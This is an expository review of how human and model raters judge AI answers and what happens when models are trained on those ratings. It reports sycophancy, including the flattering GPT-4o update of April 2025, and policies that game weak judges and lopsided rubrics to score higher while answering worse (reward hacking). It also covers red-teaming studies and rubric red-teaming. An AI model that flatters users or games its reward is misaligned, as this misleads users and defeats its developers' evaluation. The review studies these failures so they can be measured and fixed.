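| Translation | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Changing the raters made the larger difference. On the same scale, the crowdworkers' average scores for the ten translations fell within a range of half a point, while the professionals' ranged over almost two points. Crowdworkers rated two machine translations above the human paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because such translations are easy to check, whereas professionals could see that the free version was correct. For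 Chinese to English, crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. The professionals ranked both human translations highest without using a list of errors.

Switching the professionals to error marking left the ranking of systems mostly unchanged. It made more difference for single sentences. Excluding ties, the two methods put only about 75% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall's tau of about 0.5). Freitag and colleagues recommend error marking when systems are close in quality and consider the simple scale good enough for ranking many systems.

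The study can't show that error marking was more accurate, because the researchers used it as their standard of truth. It also can't show how much a list would have helped crowdworkers, because none of them marked errors. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a list wouldn't have helped much, since their crowdworkers had one and still missed most factual errors.

### When "is accurate" works as a criterion

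A criterion lowers a bad answer's score only if the rater notices the fault:

expected penalty = weight × chance that the rater notices.

Comparing the crowdworkers' error rates with the researchers' gives a rough estimate of how likely raters are to notice an error. If everything the crowdworkers flagged was a real error, they noticed about 57% of the errors in cautious outputs and 9% of those in authoritative ones. On a criterion worth 10 points, an error would then lower a cautious output's score by 5.7 points on average and an authoritative output's score by 0.9. Doubling the criterion's weight would double both penalties, so a model would still score higher by sounding authoritative.

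A pharmacist writing the ibuprofen rubric can avoid this by replacing "states nothing false" with "does not say that food removes the bleeding risk", which raters can check without medical knowledge. The pharmacist has already done the difficult part, which may be why people did so well with the human-written rubrics in *RubricBench*. But this works only for falsehoods that the pharmacist thinks of.

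A model judge can have the knowledge to catch other errors but not use it unless prompted. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same Claude 2 reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers, though it still did much worse than a perfect judge would have. The exchange was in effect a minimal rubric, and it helped because the reward model apparently already had some information about what was true.

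Other criteria encourage inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one small model on a rubric that emphasized it and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. On average, the first model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The first model did so more often for all 20 values, and for supportiveness the difference was 6 points.

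The researchers searched for values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. So the experiment shows that a kind-sounding criterion can reward sycophancy, but it doesn't show that most do. A reader can still find the phrase about contentious corrections and delete it.

### Giving raters something to check with

When checking answers takes too much effort, a developer can try to make it easier. The repaired reading experiment is a recent example. Training improved accuracy by more than 20 points when the judge and the policy both had the story, compared with almost nothing when both lacked it. The judge also saw which quotations matched the story word for word, so the policy could no longer invent quotations undetected. The experiment didn't test these changes separately, and its judge was a model rather than a person.

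There is also evidence from people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of stories and had people judge answers about them without reading them. People chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two models that argued for opposite answers and could quote the story. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model did alone.

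An aid can also mislead, as Si and colleagues (2023) found when people checking facts relied too much on a model's convincing but wrong explanations. Debate limits this danger because an opponent has a reason to attack a bad argument. Wen and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly tested such aids on ordinary errors rather than on subtly misleading answers. Their own programmers could run any test they liked, but testing helps only if people think of tests that expose the errors. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but approved more of the wrong programs.

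For a question like the one about ibuprofen, the most useful aid might be the relevant page of a drug reference. Raters could use it to check the line about the meal in less time than it takes to read a debate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several kinds of judgment available when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users. OpenAI later wrote that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about users' mental health. The company withdrew it within days.

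OpenAI says that its automated tests before the launch generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's tests before deployment tracked sycophancy either.

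OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update. The programmer Willison (2025) considers this decision its biggest mistake. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the episode, OpenAI explained that its models learn partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update.

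Both the warning and the false reassurance came partly from overall impressions. The users were judging replies written to them, often about their own plans and feelings, where flattery works best. The testers had tried many models and could tell this one was different, though they couldn't say exactly how.

How much weight such a feeling deserves depends on how often testers also have it about good updates. If they object to two-thirds of bad updates and one-third of good ones, and one update in twenty is bad, an objection raises the chance that an update is bad from 5% to about 10%. That would hardly justify canceling a launch, but it would justify spending a few days looking for the cause. OpenAI could have used that time to run the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had published eighteen months earlier.

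## Rating red-team conversations and safety

OpenAI's testers sensed a fault in GPT-4o that none of the company's tests measured. Safety raters often have to catch problems that nobody has listed. Their job also differs from rating quality because harmful answers are rare, missing one can be far worse than overrating a dull answer, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful, and a rater catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the rater flags 90 harmful and 4,995 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. A rater who never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the answers. If a developer reads 300 ordinary conversations and finds no harm, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below 1%.

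Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which people look for a model's faults by trying to make it behave badly. This gives raters more harmful answers to examine, but the rate of harmful answers shows how often these attempts succeed, and ordinary users may encounter the same faults much less often.

Safety schemes often judge a conversation by its worst part, because one bad reply can do serious damage. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about a conversation. Under this rule, false alarms add up. A rater with a 2% chance of wrongly answering yes to each question, independently of the others, would call about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

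### Asking about harm or about one rule

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers hold 38,961 conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two possible replies. At the end of each conversation, they rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at getting the model to say something bad. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

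Three other people then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Kappa was only 0.32 across the four raters. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to yes or no, so some of the disagreement was about degree. Leaving out the person who had held the conversation raised it to 0.55. Judging some answers required knowledge of chemistry or weapons, and the researchers didn't know whether their raters had it.

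DeepMind asked raters much narrower questions about its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) sets out 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater saw one rule, held a conversation meant to make Sparrow break it, and then said whether Sparrow had. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations, less often than the model it was built from.

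Because every rating concerned a named rule, the researchers could also see where training hadn't helped, which a single safety score would have hidden. Sparrow did no better on the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare raters upsetting material.

To measure the benefit of the narrow questions, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 more conversations. Testers tried to make the model break a specific rule in about half of them and a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful", in the rest. Other raters then checked the conversations against all the rules, with two raters for each rule. They agreed more about whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than about whether it broke the general one (0.37). Like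 kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

A classifier that checked one rule at a time also detected violations better than one that judged overall safety, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. The first classifier still reached 0.81 with half the training data. But the researchers built the two classifiers differently, so checking one rule at a time may not explain the whole difference.

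The general rule caught harms that none of the specific rules covered. At least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at it contained such harms, which involved misinformation or information hazards, such as leaks of private details. If DeepMind had asked only about its listed harms, it would have counted those conversations as clean unless they broke another rule. Ganguli and colleagues ran into the same limit of a fixed list when reviewers sorted conversations into 20 topics and often chose "Other".

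Open questions also miss some harms, because people tend to look for the ones that come to mind. Testers trying to make the model break the general rule seldom got it to give financial advice, although their instructions listed that as a harm. A developer can ask both open and specific questions.

Even a well-chosen rule is only an approximate test for harm. A chatbot that tells someone to pay off a credit card before buying shares may break the rule against financial advice and still help that person.

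### When disagreement is information

Aroyo and colleagues studied disagreement by having every rater judge every conversation. They recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations, then removed 19 whose work looked careless, for example because they had rushed or given every conversation the same label. The majority label from the remaining 104 raters differed from an expert's label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The experts also write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter standard rather than noticed more problems.

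Levels of agreement differed between racial and ethnic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most on a standard reliability measure, while white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. These results are a poor basis for general claims about any group.

Individual ratings are worth keeping because a majority vote can hide disagreement. Suppose 40% of people would consider a conversation unsafe. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would flag it 32% of the time, and a majority of 104 less than 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the vote more predictable, but the final label doesn't show that two in five people would consider the conversation unsafe.

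The people who object may also know more about the harm. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) matched raters to the topic of each conversation. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of a targeted group rated hate speech and stereotypes about that group. For comparison, outsiders rated some of the same kinds of conversation. Group members said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders said so in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

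Group members differed from outsiders in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. They more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark. If few raters belonged to the group, a majority vote would lose most of what those raters noticed.

Weidinger and colleagues used arbitration when raters disagreed strongly. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. All three ratings stayed in the data. Agreement, measured by alpha, was still only 0.50, and the study didn't test whether the arbitrators' ratings were more accurate.

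The written reasons showed why raters disagreed. Some thought a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and others didn't. Some blamed the user when the model said something harmful only after being tricked. Collecting more votes can't settle such questions, because the developer has to decide what the rule means.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to find these gaps. The method infers the rules each rater seems to follow and compares them with the rules behind the official labels. One rater treated deflecting a request as an inadequate response, and another treated a follow-up question as harmful. The official labels counted both as safe, but the written policy was unclear about them.

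Disagreement among raters is error if closer attention, a better understanding of the instructions or knowledge of the relevant facts would resolve it. A developer can fix it by replacing careless raters, rewriting a rule or finding someone with the right training. If careful, informed raters still disagree when applying the same clear rule, the disagreement probably reflects their values or experience, and a majority vote removes that difference from the data.

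### What clinicians consider a safe answer

Mental health is a hard test of this distinction, because well-trained raters can still have different ideas of good care. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model-written answers on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practicing. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between answers), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

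Raters agreed least on whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Expert A gave a 4, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

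Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer could make them close the chat. The three experts disagreed by an average of 0.60 points on answers that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on those about ADHD. They disagreed just as much on answers that might reinforce hallucinations as on those about suicide.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better rubrics can't resolve such differences, but their evidence doesn't quite show that, because the criterion about limits combined several requirements. If the experts had judged separately whether an answer said it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help, Experts A and C might have agreed on both facts and disagreed only about how much the reminder mattered. Expert C also nearly always gave a score of 2, which left almost no variation for the other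 ratings to match.

More specific criteria worked better in another study, although the two studies aren't directly comparable. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation using a form with 30 items about specific behaviors. The worst behavior determined the rating for each of five aspects of safety. Agreement between the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

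This rubric settles the question that divided the psychiatrists by classifying a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. Expert C would presumably object, but could at least identify the line to dispute. The clinicians' agreement therefore shows that they could apply the rubric consistently, but is weaker evidence that its standard of safety is right. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and got feedback between rounds. Both may have increased their agreement. When they disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

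The rubric also made a specific fault easy to count. In half of the conversations, a model judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

Model judges using the same form agreed closely with the clinicians' consensus, with alphas from 0.77 to 0.82. But they missed 15% to 23% of the consensus ratings of high potential for harm. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while using ChatGPT, so even a much lower miss rate could leave many dangerous replies undetected.

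### What automatic raters count as harm

Researchers often leave safety ratings to models or simple programs without specifying what counts as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others borrowed a definition or left it to the rating tool.

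The choice of tool can change a study's conclusion. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic raters on the same 1,040 answers from two models. One of the researchers had labeled 48 of the answers harmful, under 5%, at similar rates for the two models:

| Who rated | Llama 2 answers rated harmful | Llama 3 answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
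| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Researchers could have judged Llama 3 the safer model using the HarmBench classifier and the less safe one using OpenAI's tool. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and it has no category for misinformation.

Agreement with the researcher's labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's tool to 0.81 for a model judge that gave yes/no verdicts using written criteria. This is only weak evidence in favor of written criteria, because the judges' instructions differed in other ways and the labels reflect the view of one person, who couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

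Model judges seem to have similar trouble when harm depends on specialist knowledge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence. The study had no correct labels and measured the judges' consistency instead, so its evidence about their accuracy is indirect. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), where experts supplied labels, a model judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of counseling replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, apparently because most of the replies were harmful.

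Disagreement between automatic raters can still help a developer decide what people should read. Wan and colleagues' eight raters disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher considered harmful. Someone reading only the disputed answers would have found 81% of the harmful ones by reading about a tenth of the answers. The developer would also need people to read a random sample of the answers that every automatic rater passed, because the raters don't disagree about a harm they all miss.

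## What each signal does when a model is trained on it

A rating method can rank existing answers well and still work poorly as a training signal, because training searches for high-scoring answers and finds kinds that nobody had seen when testing the method.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled a score that covers only some of the qualities a person cares about, when all of those qualities compete for limited resources. At first, raising the score can improve the result overall. Later, the only way to raise it is to take resources from the qualities it leaves out. They proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete score indefinitely makes the result arbitrarily bad for the person.

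### A hundred units of effort

Suppose an answer has 100 units of effort to divide between coverage and accuracy, and its true value is

value = √coverage + √accuracy.

The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. An even split is best, with a value of 7.07 + 7.07, or 14.1.

Now suppose a rubric measures the same two qualities but gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

score = 0.9 × √coverage + 0.1 × √accuracy.

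This score is highest when the effort spent on each quality is proportional to the square of its weight, a ratio of 81 to 1. Training therefore puts 98.8 units of effort into coverage and 1.2 into accuracy, for a true value of 9.9 + 1.1 = 11.0.

A developer watching only the score wouldn't notice the loss. If the untrained model wastes 40 of its 100 units, training might go like this:

| Stage | Coverage | Accuracy | Rubric score | True value |
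|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 | 30 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Partway | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Fully optimized | 98.8 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 11.0 |

The rubric is a good guide up to the middle row, and then following it undoes the whole gain.

A holistic rater can cause the same kind of loss. Suppose the rater weights coverage, accuracy and style equally, though style adds nothing to the true value. Training then puts a third of the effort into each, and the value falls to 5.77 + 5.77, or 11.5. That is slightly better than the rubric's result, but different weights can easily reverse the order. If style counted 20% more than each of the other two, the value would be 10.8. A rubric with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 13.1.

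Real models have no fixed budget, and training can improve several qualities at once. But coverage and accuracy still compete, because each added claim could be wrong and longer answers make the important paragraph harder to find.

### Reward models trained on overall verdicts

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on holistic signals. A large "gold" reward model labeled comparisons in place of people, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell, much like the last column of the table above.

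They found simple formulas for the curve. When the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks the best, the gain in gold score is roughly

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. Gao and colleagues' gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment shows what happens when one model imperfectly imitates another, without measuring people's own errors.

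*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined what reward models learn from people by comparing the models' preferences with those of human raters on pairs of answers that isolated a single feature, such as verbosity. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models favored features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The researchers traced this to training data in which the features appeared at different rates in the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected. For example, a pharmacist might choose a longer answer because it mentions bleeding, and a reward model could learn from that choice to score longer answers higher.

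*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models still show sycophancy, overconfidence and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles. This sensitivity to style can inflate a policy's reward if the reward model was built on the same base model and favors its phrasing.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a widely used reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. One possible reason is that short answers leave less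 room for qualifications.

The effort example is too simple to produce this result, because removing style from the rater's verdict would free effort for both coverage and accuracy. In a real reward model, length, confidence and quality are correlated, and optimization pressure can shift to whichever feature is still rewarded.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The developer has to train or select with the corrected reward, then check the new answers for several biases at once. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked. Their proof also covers rubric rewards, so a developer who adds "is concise" to a rubric faces the same problem.

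### Judges that give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways training can exploit a rubric. In verifier failure, the model judge marks a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it. In rubric failure, the judge applies the criteria correctly, but the criteria leave out something important.

To measure verifier failure, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three still stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, later checked the same answers against the same criteria but was not used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

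Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the criteria that the weaker judge newly credited in medicine were wrongly credited, although it had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's answers. Training had pushed the policy toward answers that the judge rewarded by mistake. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

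The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a related claim instead of the required one. For example, it might mark "explains why ibuprofen raises the bleeding risk" as met when the answer only mentions the risk. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Repeating each verdict, as in *RAR²*, would help only where the judge's errors vary from one check to the next.

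Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. The probabilities with and without the rubric converge as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker judge, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's own scores did not show this peak and kept rising almost to the end of training.

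### When the rubric is the problem

Using the stronger judge didn't prevent rubric failure. After medical training with that judge, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The overall decline was smaller with the stronger training judge than with the weaker one, but it didn't disappear. In science, where the result was closest to even, these judges preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time.

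The rubrics' weights may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Those that reward avoiding something or require the judge to verify claims had 8.6%. These proportions are close to the 0.9 and 0.1 in the effort example. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion criteria and 22.5% on the other group.

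This evidence about the cause is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train on rubrics with different proportions. They also ran each configuration only once. The judges without a rubric were models, so the 78.4% doesn't show what physicians would have preferred.

The comparison also favors the judges without a rubric because the policy had never trained against them. If it had, it might have learned to exploit their weaknesses too, as policies do with learned reward models. The result therefore supports using an overall verdict to check a policy trained on a rubric more than it supports training on that verdict.

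### More coverage, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with newer models and more repetitions. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its coverage score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage was scored on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness was scored on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

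The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. In another answer, it didn't advise calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters in. The untrained model scored well on appropriateness, but partly because its short, cautious answers left out most of what the other criteria required.

The harm varied by field. The researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, and had two model judges compare each with the untrained model without a rubric:

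| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training on rubrics improved writing by every measure here. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model even though it scored lower on appropriateness. In science, a developer relying on one judge would have concluded that training almost always helped, while a developer relying on the other would have concluded that it almost always hurt. Nobody knows which judge people would have agreed with, so claims of rubric failure that rest on a single model's overall verdict deserve some suspicion.

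The researchers found part of the medical problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recomputing the reward. Naming a listed item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower it at all. In science, naming an item usually made no difference because the criteria required things like derivations. That may be why the problem was smaller in science than in medicine.

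*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the worse answers more to adding up points than to the criteria themselves. The researchers kept the wording of the medical criteria but changed how the judge combined them. When the judge read the whole list and gave one score, as in the best version of Gunjal and colleagues' rubric training, appropriateness ended at 36.7 instead of 26.0. Changing the weights or shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference.

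That is good evidence that addition does harm, but even the best way of combining the criteria recovered only about 38% of the loss. The researchers attribute the rest to the reward still adding points across groups of criteria. But when they put all the criteria into a single all-or-nothing group, which leaves nothing to add, appropriateness was still only 36.9. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics leave out important faults, fits this result better.

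### Grouping criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. In the original ibuprofen rubric, the criteria on bleeding risk (3 points), the alternative (2) and the absence of false statements (2) could form a safety group, and those on the doctor (2) and the dose (1) a follow-up group. Answer A fails the safety group because of its line about the meal, so it gets only the 3 follow-up points and scores 0.3. Answer B passes only the safety group and scores 0.7.

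Grouping also changes what is worth improving. Suppose the policy names the risk and the alternative 90% of the time each but avoids false statements only half the time, and that these are independent. Making false statements 10 percentage points rarer raises the expected reward by 0.02 under addition, and by

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.057

under grouping. Once a policy has most of a group right, the missing piece becomes the most valuable one.

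In the study, a model divided each rubric into two to five groups and gave each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Appropriateness ended at 36.8, above the 26.0 from ordinary addition but below the untrained model's 54.1. Coverage was also higher, at 35.0. The trained model's reply about the baby's fever was half as long and met both physician criteria. The grouped version also had the best average across seven benchmarks, although it did slightly worse than ordinary rubric training on one that rewards broad research answers. With only one group, however, all-or-nothing credit gave every answer the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets that GRPO compares, so the policy learned nothing from those sets.

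### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left the rubrics unchanged but ignored a random part of each one at every training step. It scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change, on average, which answer gets the higher reward, but it adds noise where a lead depends on few criteria. If half the criteria are dropped, an answer that leads only because it says "see a doctor" loses its lead half the time, while one that leads on six independent criteria and trails on none almost never does. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion is therefore reinforced less consistently.

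GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers as a check. During ordinary medical training of an 8-billion-parameter model, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score for the answers over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

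Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score Claude gave fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could use the stronger judge for occasional checks might have done about as well by stopping training early. Claude also scored rubric criteria, so the experiment mainly tested protection against a weak judge, not against a rubric with important omissions.

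Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward tidy organization and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises that to 50%, and this change further improved results in both fields. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

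### Attacking the rubric first

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) red-teamed rubrics before training. One model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks, and another confirms that the fault is serious. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if it lowers the bad answer's score and passes a review. The process can run for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia.

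With the revised rubrics, a judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. When a model described possible faults without writing the bad answers, the figure was only 71.7%. Writing the bad answers may help with the problem Gunjal and colleagues noticed, that models are poor at anticipating pitfalls. A model asked to cheat produces a concrete pitfall, and a reviewer can check whether it is real.

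Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers didn't track whether quality peaked and then fell during training. The method also depends on a model detecting the fault. If the models label the claim that a meal makes ibuprofen safe as correct, they won't count it as a successful attack.

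Adding criteria that penalize faults creates another difficulty. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that model judges are often too lenient toward their own answers, especially on HealthBench criteria of this kind. The leniency can persist even when a program can check the criterion. When programs had failed a coding test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own had passed about 20 times as often as it did for those from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The bias was significantly worse when judges compared whole answers in pairs. The study involved no training, but its results are a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the model being trained.

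### Stated and unstated targets

These experiments support the main safety argument for rubrics, that people can inspect a stated criterion. Because the criteria were written down, Mahmoud and colleagues could count how much weight went to including things. Developers can also probe a reward model by changing one feature of an answer and seeing how the score changes, but they will find only the biases they think to test for. An unstated preference for length or confidence can shape a policy for a whole training run before anyone suspects it.

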